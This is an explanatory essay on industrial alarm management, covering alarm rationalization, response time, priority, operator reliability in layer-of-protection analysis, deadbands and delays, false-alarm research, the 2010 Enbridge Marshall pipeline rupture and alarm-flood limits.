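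A designer can act on both findings. The system should monitor for faults that nobody expects, and operators should have tools for following up the faults they suspect. They should be able to call up trends, compare readings and set reminders without searching through many screens. Temporary changes to alarms should be easy to see and expire, since the next shift may not know about them.

Operators also need to be able to see when automation is having difficulty. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the drum's controller does when the outlet filter clogs. She recommended that automatic systems monitor the process for unusual movement and make their own failures obvious. On the drum, this could mean a warning when the valve is much further open than usual for the current flow, even though the level is still at 50%. In *Not Automation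 Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw similarly argues that human factors specialists working on aircraft should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but still leads to an accident.

Showing operators more of what automation is doing may not be enough when it carries out whole procedures. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that operators benefited from seeing what the automation was doing when it controlled individual components. In another experiment, they did not find this benefit with automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. They advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that works more like an agent.

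Bainbridge thought that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual shutdown is feasible when the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, well-practised responses can give operators more time, but they must rehearse them often on a realistic simulator.

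Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator where manual control would be absurd. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need practice in solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures can't cover every case, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Frequent alarms at least give operators regular experience of thinking about the process. Operators get the least of this experience at the plants that run best, so those plants may have to spend the most on training.

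## Deciding what gets an alarm, an automatic shutdown or neither

Operators can't watch for every fault or respond to every alarm an engineer could configure. For each abnormal condition, somebody has to decide whether to alert the operator, let equipment respond automatically, or only record the condition. A team makes these decisions one alarm at a time in a review called alarm rationalization.

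### How a team reviews an alarm

A company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out how its sites will prioritize alarms, display them and control changes to them. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, written by two members of ISA's alarm committee, describes a review team drawn from operations, process control, maintenance and safety. For a new plant, the team collects candidate alarms from piping diagrams, hazard studies and operating procedures. An existing plant has a list of alarms, but often no record of the reason for each one.

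The review team asks what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator can do about it, whether there is time to do it, and whether another alarm already indicates the same condition. A proposed alarm has to pass all four tests. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* puts the choice of alarm limit near the end of the review. This order makes sense because the team can't choose a limit until it knows how long the response takes.

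The worst result of a rising level in the drum is an overflow, but a separate trip shuts off the inflow at 95%. If the operator ignores the high-level alarm and the trip works, the plant loses production but nothing spills. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* explains that designers of a trip consider the worst possible consequence, while a rationalization team considers the consequence that the operator can prevent. A team that writes "overflow" beside every level alarm will have too many alarms that look critical.

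A completed record for the drum might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm and limit | Drum level high, 80% |
| Likely causes | Clogged outlet filter, stuck outlet valve, stopped pump, surge in the inflow |
| How to confirm | Compare inflow with outflow; check the second level gauge |
| Consequence of no action | Trip at 95%, with several hours of lost production |
| Operator's response | Open the filter bypass; if the level keeps rising, cut the inflow |
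| Time available | 15 minutes |
| Time needed | 12 minutes |
| Priority | Medium |

The line on how to confirm an alarm needs care, because the indications it lists may come from the same instrument as the alarm. *PSA-Z Annunciator Response*, a nuclear plant's 190-page set of instructions for one panel of alarm lamps, lists five other indications for verifying a high gamma radiation alarm. At least four of them, including a red light and a horn, come from the same radiation monitor as the alarm. They can show that the lamp is working, but if the monitor is faulty, they will be wrong too.

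Many candidate alarms fail the review. Nicholas Sands, an engineer at DuPont, recalls in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* that the company once had alarms for a pump switching on and off as the level in a tank rose and fell. The pump empties the tank as it should even if nobody responds to "pump started", so the operator has nothing to do. The team deletes the alarm and lets the system log each start. If the pump fails to start, the tank's high-level alarm will still sound.

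HSE's *Control systems* also recommends logging conditions that don't deserve the operator's attention, but notes that somebody may have to review the log so that maintenance staff act on faults in time.

Teams are often afraid to delete an alarm because they assume it was created for a reason. Sometimes that fear is justified, since a hazard study may have counted on the operator's response to that alarm. A good record lets a later team check the reason instead of guessing. Chemical Processing also recommends periodically comparing the records with the running system to catch unauthorized changes.

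### Whether there is time to respond

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets the principle that an alarm should leave operators enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation escalates. A team can check this with a simple inequality:

*time from alarm to harm > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the action to take effect*

Suppose liquid enters the drum 4 cubic metres a minute faster than it leaves. The operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and command a valve to close, and the valve takes another 2 minutes to stop the flow. The drum gains up to 48 cubic metres in those 12 minutes, so the alarm must sound while the drum still has room for at least that much.

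If the drum holds 400 cubic metres, each percentage point of level represents 4 cubic metres and the operator needs 12 points of room. The alarm limit can then be no higher than 88% to prevent an overflow at 100%, or 83% to prevent the trip at 95%. A limit of 80% gives the operator three minutes more than needed to prevent the trip.

If the drum filled five times as fast, the level would rise 60 points in the same 12 minutes, and the alarm would have to sound at 35% for the operator to prevent the trip. The level is normally around 50%, so the alarm would always be on. No alarm limit would make the operator an adequate safeguard against this fault, so the designer has to provide an automatic shut-off, reduce the maximum inflow or build a larger drum.

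The result depends heavily on the 10-minute figure, which is hard to verify. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) assumes that an operator needs 10 minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement turn around, so some responses must take longer. At Toledo, the operators had still not found the source of the liquid six or seven minutes after the mix drum's alarm.

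The inequality also doesn't account for other alarms sounding at the same time. If two alarms arrive together and each needs ten minutes of the operator's attention, the second problem may not be solved for twenty minutes. A team can allow for this by setting the limit lower, but then the alarm will sound more often during ordinary fluctuations, and operators may stop trusting it.

### What priority is for

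When several alarms are waiting, priority should help the operator choose which to deal with first. Teams usually derive it from the severity of the consequence and the time available. In the method that E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* describes, the team takes the most severe consequence and adjusts the priority for urgency. A simple version might be:

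| Consequence of no action | Over 30 minutes available | 10 to 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |
| Lost production or damaged equipment | Low | Medium | High |
| Serious injury or major release | Medium | High | High |

The drum alarm gets medium priority because lost production is at stake and operators have 15 minutes to respond. The right-hand column suits only responses that operators can complete quickly, such as stopping a pump with a single command. If the response takes longer than the time available, raising the priority won't help.

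The team needs to apply the same scale to every alarm. According to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemical company Solvay based its matrix on the rules it already used for corporate risk, which covered people, the environment, assets, quality and productivity. Some sites also set fixed rules, such as E2G's example of giving the highest priority to every alarm that indicates an immediate danger to life or health.

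The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that about 80% of the alarms operators receive should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If 100 alarms arrived during an upset, an operator who looked at the high-priority ones first would have five to read under that distribution, but 87 under Milford Haven's mix of priorities, where sorting them would save hardly any time.

Engineers can often make a reasonable case for giving one more alarm a high priority, but each addition makes the label less useful for the others. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore recommends a full review when the distribution of priorities is badly skewed, rather than correcting it one alarm at a time. The percentages are targets for a typical plant, and a team shouldn't downgrade a dangerous condition to meet them. If a plant keeps producing large numbers of correctly classified high-priority alarms, the alarm system can't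 solve the underlying problem.

### Counting the operator as a layer of protection

Operators will sometimes miss an alarm or respond to it wrongly, even when its limit and priority are right. Analysts can estimate how much this matters with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the estimated frequency of an initiating event, such as a valve sticking shut, by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

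Analysts commonly assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. If an event happens once in 10 years, the operator's response then reduces the frequency of harm to once in 100 years. If the company's target is no more than once in 10,000 years, other safeguards must reduce the frequency by a further factor of 100. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 would be enough, as would two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten.

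exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) works through a longer chain, which begins with a loss of cooling water once every two years. The process design fails to contain the problem one time in 100, the operator fails one time in five, the relief valve fails seven times in 100, and the escaping material ignites three times in ten. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3, or about 2.1 fires in 100,000 years. If the operator failed half the time, the result would be 2.5 times as high. The final number looks precise, but it can be no better than the estimate of how the operator will behave.

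HSE gives one failure in 10 as the typical figure for a well-designed system. It accepts that a site may achieve one in 100, but no better, if the site takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking all of them. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit in LOPA, while others allowed a hundredfold reduction in risk.

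### Where the error figures come from

The best-known early source of such figures is Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written for the American nuclear industry. They estimated that an operator who receives a single alarm at a steadily running plant would fail to start responding in time once in 10,000 occasions. An interruption raised the estimate to once in 1,000.

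If the operator silenced the alarm and then forgot it, its lamp would stay lit among perhaps 20 others. Swain and Guttmann estimated that the operator would overlook the lamp in 95% of later hourly checks. With four checks left in the shift, the chance of overlooking it every time is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Swain and Guttmann's one in 10,000 and HSE's one in ten measure different failures, so the lower figure does not show that HSE's is too pessimistic. HSE's figure is the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action when a safety function depends on it. Swain and Guttmann's is the chance that the operator fails to begin any response, correct or not, and they put the chance of misreading an alarm lamp at about one in 1,000.

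The conditions also differ. The handbook assumes that operators become less reliable as more alarms compete for their attention, and it treats an alarm that sounds among several separately from one that sounds alone. It also suggests that a history of false alarms could raise the failure rate for even a single alarm tenfold or more. Staff interviewed at nuclear plants of the time estimated that 15% to 50% of the alarms in a shift were false.

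Swain and Guttmann called their alarm estimates speculative and took their evidence about false alarms from studies of guard duty. Their figures are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what one operator will do. Todd Stauffer and two colleagues, writing in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), warn that with a poor alarm system the operator's failure rate can easily approach 50%. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10 years would cause harm about once in 20 years, and the three would no longer count the operator as a protection layer.

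### Conditions for claiming the credit

*Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012) applies the four usual tests for a protection layer to alarms. An alarm must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable to count in the risk calculation.

For the drum, "specific" means the alarm and the response must deal with the event being analyzed. Opening the filter bypass helps with a clogged filter, but not with a surge in inflow. "Auditable" means the company can show, from tests and records, that the alarm works and that operators know what to do. The Toledo refinery could hardly have shown this for its mix drum alarm, which had no written instructions.

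An alarm can easily lose its independence from the control system without anyone noticing. If the drum's alarm shares a sensor with the level controller, one stuck sensor makes both fail, so the analyst can't multiply their failure rates. HSE therefore says a safety-related alarm should be separate from the process control system, unless that system also meets safety standards.

Two alarms for the same operator are not fully independent, because an operator who is too busy to respond to the first may also be too busy to respond to the second. If two alarms each failed one time in ten and were independent, both would fail one time in 100. Swain and Guttmann provide a way to adjust for dependence. When dependence is high, an operator who misses the first alarm has a 55% chance of missing the second. Both then fail 5.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.55), so the second alarm improves the risk reduction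 from tenfold to about eighteenfold, rather than to a hundredfold.

The last test, dependability, covers the whole chain. Rockwell Automation's *Harnessing synergy between alarm management and process safety in process automation* requires the sensor, control logic, display and operator together to fail no more than one time in ten. If the operator fails 10% of the time and the equipment 5%, the chain succeeds only about 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). Strictly, then, an operator who succeeds nine times in ten isn't reliable enough for the tenfold credit, because the equipment can fail too. Darwin Logerot, of the automation supplier Emerson, questions in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (2022) whether companies do enough to ensure that 90% chance of success.

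British guidance becomes stricter as a site claims more risk reduction from an alarm. HSE treats any alarm credited with reducing the risk of a major accident as "highly managed", which brings extra requirements for documentation, training and testing. If the site claims more than a tenfold reduction, the alarm and the operator's response become part of a safety instrumented system, under the standard that also governs automatic shutdowns. For safety-related alarms, HSE recommends a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The alarm should have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active, and the site should verify that the operator's workload allows the claimed performance.

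### Whether safety should rest on a person

In its 1997 report on the Milford Haven explosion, HSE went beyond asking for better alarms and recommended that "ultimate plant safety" should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. The fast emptying of the flare drum had come to depend on such a response.

*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues for using operators as a safeguard. Operators can diagnose a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown, whereas a simple trip stops the process whenever its sensor crosses the limit. Instruments fail too, so human error alone is a weak reason not to rely on operators. Operators can also combine information in ways that no designer anticipated.

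These positions conflict less than they seem to. HSE objects to making the operator the last safeguard, and its later guidance allows sites to count an operator's response as one safeguard among several. But the strongest argument for operators, that they can handle what nobody foresaw, doesn't support giving them credit in LOPA. The analysis covers only foreseen events, and a response must be simple enough to need little judgement to receive credit. A company should want operators who can improvise, but it has no sound way to quantify how often they will succeed.

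An operator who can dismiss a false alarm can also dismiss a real one. If a wrong decision would only reduce production, it may be worth giving the operator a chance to prevent a needless shutdown. If it could kill someone, and engineers can define the dangerous condition in advance, the process should shut down automatically without waiting for the operator to agree. An earlier alarm can still give the operator a chance to correct the problem before the shutdown.

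A neutrino detector at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, combines these arrangements. Its two vessels each hold roughly 400 tons of liquid argon, which would build up pressure if it warmed. As Abd Alrahman, Abratenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab*, two valves on each vessel vent gas to hold the pressure at 150 millibars above atmospheric. A larger valve begins to regulate at 175 millibars, and a separate hardware circuit forces it open at 200. If the pressure still rises, mechanical relief devices open at 320, so the vessel's protection doesn't depend on anyone answering an alarm.

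For other faults, the system acts first and then alerts a person. A loss of vacuum around an argon pipe may mean that argon is leaking, which could displace the oxygen in the building. The controls stop the argon pump, speed up the ventilation and raise a critical alarm, and people evacuate. The pump can't restart until someone acknowledges the stop. Some less serious stops clear automatically once conditions return to normal, and these usually raise a non-critical alarm or none.

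Critical alarms at Fermilab go to a coordinator's phone at any hour, while notifications of non-critical ones wait until business hours. An alarm that can wait that long hardly meets ISA's requirement for a timely response, so a stricter review might turn many of the non-critical alarms into maintenance messages.

### Cost and results

At five minutes per alarm, a full rationalization of 6,000 alarms would take a team of five 500 hours of meetings, or 2,500 hours of staff time, before anyone changes the control system. Difficult alarms will take much longer. Some sites have little choice but to do at least part of this work. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) note in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that HSE requires major-hazard sites to show that they designed their alarm systems properly and keep them under review.

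The IChemE Safety Centre describes a cheaper first step for existing plants, which is to fix the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It recommends a full review if this does not bring the alarm rate down to target, or if the alarm priorities are badly distributed.

At Toledo, silencing the six most frequent alarms would have cut the average before the fire from about 102 alarms every ten minutes to a little over 50, with far less work than reviewing the whole system. But the operators would still have received about five times as many alarms as the usual threshold for a flood.

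Good before-and-after results from sites that rationalized their alarms are hard to find. HPOG's *Alarm handling* quotes a trade editorial's estimate that a typical plant could save about $3.5 million a year through good control during incidents. That estimate covers better control in general and doesn't separate out the savings from reviewing alarms. Much of the advice for rationalization also comes from consultancies and suppliers that sell help with it.

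Before committing to the changes, a site can estimate how much they would reduce the number of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the alarms from the past month or year and working out which ones operators would still have received under the new settings. This doesn't predict whether operators will respond better to the alarms that remain. To find that out, the site would have to compare how often, before and after the review, operators carried out the recorded response within the recorded time.

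## Setting alarm limits so that operators can believe them

An alarm can pass every test in a rationalization review and still sound when nothing is wrong, because sensor readings fluctuate and sometimes cross the limit by chance. An operator who has found nothing wrong after the last ten alarms has good reason to give the eleventh less attention. Engineers can reduce false alarms by moving the limit or adding a delay before the alarm sounds, but both changes also make the alarm slower to signal a real fault.

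### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

The false alarm rate is the share of readings from a healthy process that fall on the alarm side of the limit. The missed alarm rate is the share of readings during a fault that fall on the normal side. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm.

Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, works through an example in which healthy readings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A fault raises the average to 2 and doubles the scatter. The table shows the effect of raising the alarm limit. A delay of zero means that the first reading after the fault sets off the alarm.

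| Alarm limit | False alarm rate | Missed alarm rate | Average delay (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23% | 27% | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 93% | 14 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 almost eliminates false alarms but makes the alarm delay about six times as long. At a limit of 3, the missed alarm rate is 69%, meaning that 69% of individual readings during a fault don't set off the alarm. If the fault persists, though, one of the next few readings usually does.

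For simplicity, Adnan looks for the limit at which the false and missed alarm rates are equal. That treats the two errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. If a missed alarm could lead to hours of lost production and a false one takes a minute of the operator's time, the site should accept more false alarms.

The limit must also leave the operator enough time to respond, which for the drum's alarm meant a limit no higher than 83%.

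### Deadbands and on-delays

Engineers can often get rid of false alarms without moving the limit. With a deadband of *h*, a high alarm starts when the measurement rises above the limit *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*. Suppose the drum's alarm has a limit of 80% and a deadband of 2 points, and successive readings are 79.5, 80.4, 79.6, 80.2, 79.1, 80.6 and 77.8. The operator would get three alarms without the deadband but only one with it, starting at 80.4 and clearing at 77.8.

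A deadband helps most when a measurement hovers around its limit. If the drum's average level was exactly at its 80% limit and random noise pushed each one-second reading above or below it, about 900 new alarms would start every hour. By Adnan's formula, a deadband of three standard deviations would reduce that to about five. But a deadband does almost nothing to prevent alarms from isolated spikes when the level is usually well below the limit, because the first reading above the limit still starts an alarm.

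An on-delay deals with those spikes by sounding the alarm only after several successive readings above the limit. If a normally distributed signal is sampled every second and the limit is three standard deviations above its mean, each reading has a 0.135% chance of crossing the limit. About 117 of the 86,400 readings in a day therefore cross it falsely. The chance that two successive readings both cross is 0.135% squared, or about 1.8 in a million, so requiring two readings reduces false alarms to about one every 6.4 days.

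Suppose a fault moves the mean up to the limit. Each reading then has an even chance of being above the limit, like a coin toss. On average, it takes two readings to get one above the limit and six to get two in a row.

| Successive readings required | False alarms | Average readings needed to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 a day | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 6.4 days | 6 |
| 3 | 1 in about 13 years | 14 |

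Four extra seconds of delay would remove over 99% of the false alarms if the noise in each reading were independent of the noise in the one before, but real signals drift. A level that is slightly high now will probably still be slightly high a second later. If half of the readings above the limit were followed by another one above it, the two-reading rule would let through about 29 false alarms a day instead of one every 6.4 days. To get the benefit in the table, the delay has to be much longer than the time the signal takes to drift back.

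Adnan's formulas depend on the same assumption. They also require the engineer to know how readings are distributed both in normal operation and during a fault. Plants have plenty of data on normal operation, but may have none on a fault that has never happened.

An engineer who has the data can use the formulas to check whether a design is feasible. Adnan sets a target of at most 4% false alarms, 3% missed alarms and an average delay of six samples, and then varies the number of successive readings needed to start or clear the alarm. Requiring three readings leaves both error rates at 6.4%, and requiring five raises the delay to 7.7 samples. Requiring four meets the target, with both error rates at 2.6% and a delay of about five samples. If the process could tolerate a delay of only three samples, no setting would work, and the engineer would need a better measurement or an automatic response.

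Another option is to smooth the signal before comparing it with the limit. In one of Adnan's simulations, averaging the last eight readings cut false alarms from 39 to none and missed alarms from 263 to 31, but delayed the alarm by six seconds.

Adnan's thesis is part of a line of research on optimal alarm design by Iman Izadi, Tongwen Chen, Sirish Shah and their colleagues. *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2012) uses the same three measures to assess alarms with on-delays and off-delays. An off-delay keeps an alarm active through a brief return to normal. *On the use of delay timers and latches for efficient alarm design* (Kondaveeti, Izadi and colleagues, 2011) also covers latches, which hold an alarm on once it has started.

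The best setting can change with how the plant is running. In *A Study on the Relation between Alarm Deadbands and Optimal Alarm Limits*, Naghoosi, Izadi and Chen doubt that operators would accept a deadband that keeps changing, so they prefer to estimate a fixed one from historical data. A fixed setting is easier to understand, but engineers should check it against data from startups and other unusual conditions as well as steady running.

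### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in 1 check in 1,000, and the detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly fires on 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also fire on 999 of the 99,900 healthy checks. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

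Catching every fault would barely raise the share of real alarms, to 100 in 1,099. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. Better maintenance lowers the share, so alarms may be least believable in the safest plants. If faults became ten times rarer and the detector stayed the same, only about 1% of alarms would be real.

A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If an independent instrument with the same accuracy had to confirm each alarm, about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 91% would be real. One more fault in every hundred would be missed. These figures hold only if the instruments are truly independent.

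### How people respond to unreliable alarms

An operator who knows that 9% of alarms are real can reasonably leave most of them until after other work, but may also put off the real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and credit the term to Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in 1984. In laboratory experiments published in 1995, Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to unreliable alarms, and Bliss and colleagues found that people responded to fewer of them.

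Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well while it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and failures that the alarm misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a failure they had to report.

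Eight students had no alarm and eight had a perfect one. The other two groups of eight had unreliable alarms that each made 32 errors. One caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 healthy trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

False alarms did more harm than misses. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students told failures from healthy trials on a scale where zero means guessing. The average was 2.04 with the alarm prone to false alarms, 2.61 with the one prone to misses, and 3.03 with no alarm. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms also steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded. They were apparently checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. They also steered worse than students whose alarm missed failures, but this difference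 was not statistically significant.

These students still responded to 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% among students whose alarm was perfect, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones. In this experiment, false alarms mainly took up attention and led students to report failures that had not happened. However, the groups were small, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

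Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more reassuring. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports the same pattern in 497 alerts from five facilities.

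Air traffic controllers were already watching the traffic, so the alert backed up what they could usually see for themselves. When a conflict was harder to visualize, they relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. An unanswered alert is a poor measure of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

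The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In both the student experiment and the air traffic study, slightly under half of the alarms were false and people could check the situation for themselves. Neither study shows what operators do when over 90% of alarms are false and the facts are hard to check.

### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

Pipeline leak alarms may come closer to that situation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz's estimate that 99 in 100 are false. This is a rule of thumb, but a 2010 accident in Michigan shows how a history of false alarms can affect a control room. The main account of the accident is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

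Enbridge's operators ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Software compared expected flow with metered flow and raised an alarm when too much oil seemed to be missing. The software was known to be unreliable during column separation, when low pressure lets some of the oil turn to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. Pumping in more oil normally closes the gap. But a rupture also empties part of the pipe, so it can produce the same indication.

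The pipe burst near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms appeared within seconds, and a leak alarm followed within five minutes. The analyst responsible for interpreting leak alarms attributed it to column separation. The alarm soon cleared by itself, as these alarms do when a shutdown stops the flow, and this reassured the operators.

The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and got another leak alarm eight minutes later. A different analyst gave the same explanation. After almost an hour of pumping, the pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station had never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only about 71,000 gallons had reached the far end since the restart. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking. One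 of the two." The shift lead then had the line shut down.

Later that morning the analyst told the shift lead that the alarm was "false", and the on-call supervisor approved another attempt. The operator pumped for about half an hour more. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead on the next shift asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought this was unnecessary, partly because nobody had phoned the company about a leak. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening, but firefighters had not found the source. A gas company worker reported the oil at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled.

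The NTSB thought it natural that staff suspected column separation, because they saw it often and few of them had ever experienced a rupture. One analyst said it accounted for three out of five calls in a typical shift. But that experience was a poor guide to the alarms at Marshall. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. Also, if the cause had been column separation, the pressure should have recovered as the pipe filled, but it did not.

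Enbridge had a rule that could have exposed the mistake, which required operators to shut the line down if they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. The company adopted the limit after a 1991 rupture in which its staff also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. Counted from the first leak alarm after the restart, the limit would have stopped the pumps by 4:22 a.m., about 40 minutes before they actually stopped. Instead, the shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the line.

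Besides the false alarms, the NTSB blamed poor teamwork, a tolerance for departing from procedures, and inadequate training, which included leak simulations that lacked the software's alarms. The supervisor and operators deferred to the analyst, although under the company's flowchart, the decision to restart was the operator's.

The software could not tell a leak from column separation, and better alarm settings alone would not have changed that. In such cases, the written response procedure for the alarm should give the harmless explanation, the evidence that would rule it out and a deadline for finding that evidence, so that the operator can act on the alarm without having to believe it.

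### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

A conventional alarm is either on or off, so an operator can't tell a borderline reading from an almost certain fault. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that also indicate how likely a fault is. In a simple version, the system issues a "warning" when a fault is possible and an "alarm" when it is probable. Likelihood is different from priority, since a possible explosion may deserve attention before a certain pump failure.

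In a later experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals while a detector checked a container of finished product every eight seconds. Half had an ordinary on-off alarm. The others had a likelihood alarm that responded to the same readings but marked most of them as warnings rather than full alarms. It gave 16 full alarms in 100 checks, and 14 of them were true. Half of the people in each group could also open a detailed picture of a container before deciding whether to repair it.

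People trusted the likelihood alarm more than the on-off alarm, and with it they made fewer wrong decisions about the containers and completed more orders. The detailed picture improved decisions with both alarms, but it reduced the number of orders completed only among people with the on-off alarm. People did best with the likelihood alarm and the picture together, probably because they could save their checks for doubtful cases.

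Earlier results were less consistent. Sorkin's group tested just four people and found a benefit only when their workload was heavy. In 2008, Bustamante found a benefit under a light workload too. The experiments also needed frequent faults to produce enough data in a short session. If a particular fault occurs in a plant once in several years, engineers may have too few real cases to calculate how likely an alarm is to be true.

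A likelihood label can also mislead. At Marshall, the analyst in effect gave the operators such a label by calling the alarm false, and software trained on the control centre's past alarms might well have given the alarm the same label. But even a 1% chance of a rupture would have justified sending someone to walk the line. The cleanup cost more than $767 million, and 1% of that is over $7 million, far more than the inspection would have cost.

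## Designing the alarm system for a flood

Well-chosen limits and delays reduce the number of alarms that sound when nothing is wrong. But during an upset, dozens of alarms can be true at once, more than the operator can read. Designers can hide some of these alarms, combine them or rearrange them, but each method risks concealing the one that matters.

### Where the number ten comes from

The IChemE Safety Centre defines a flood as starting when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds works like a deadband, so 14, 8, 12 and then 4 alarms in successive ten-minute periods count as one flood rather than two.

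In its 1999 guide, EEMUA described fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, a figure based on judgement. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's targets generally came from consensus estimates.

Some support came in 2004, when Reising, Downs and Bayn studied video recordings of operators handling upsets on a realistic training simulator. They recorded what operators did in response to alarms, how often and for how long, and estimated that responding to an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) combined this estimate with earlier advice not to occupy people for more than 80% of their time. That leaves 480 seconds in every ten minutes, enough for 9.8 alarms.

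Later experiments tested different alarm rates directly. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, had 39 volunteers run a simulated pipeline. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the volunteers were students, and they responded about as quickly at 10 alarms per 10 minutes as at 1, 2 or 5, but significantly more slowly at 20. Each run lasted only 10 minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than a well-designed system should produce.

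Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, then tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs, at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate a queue built up, because 30 alarms at that speed take about 13 minutes. The operators kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. When the operators repeated part of the student experiment, they performed about the same as the students at ten alarms per ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20.

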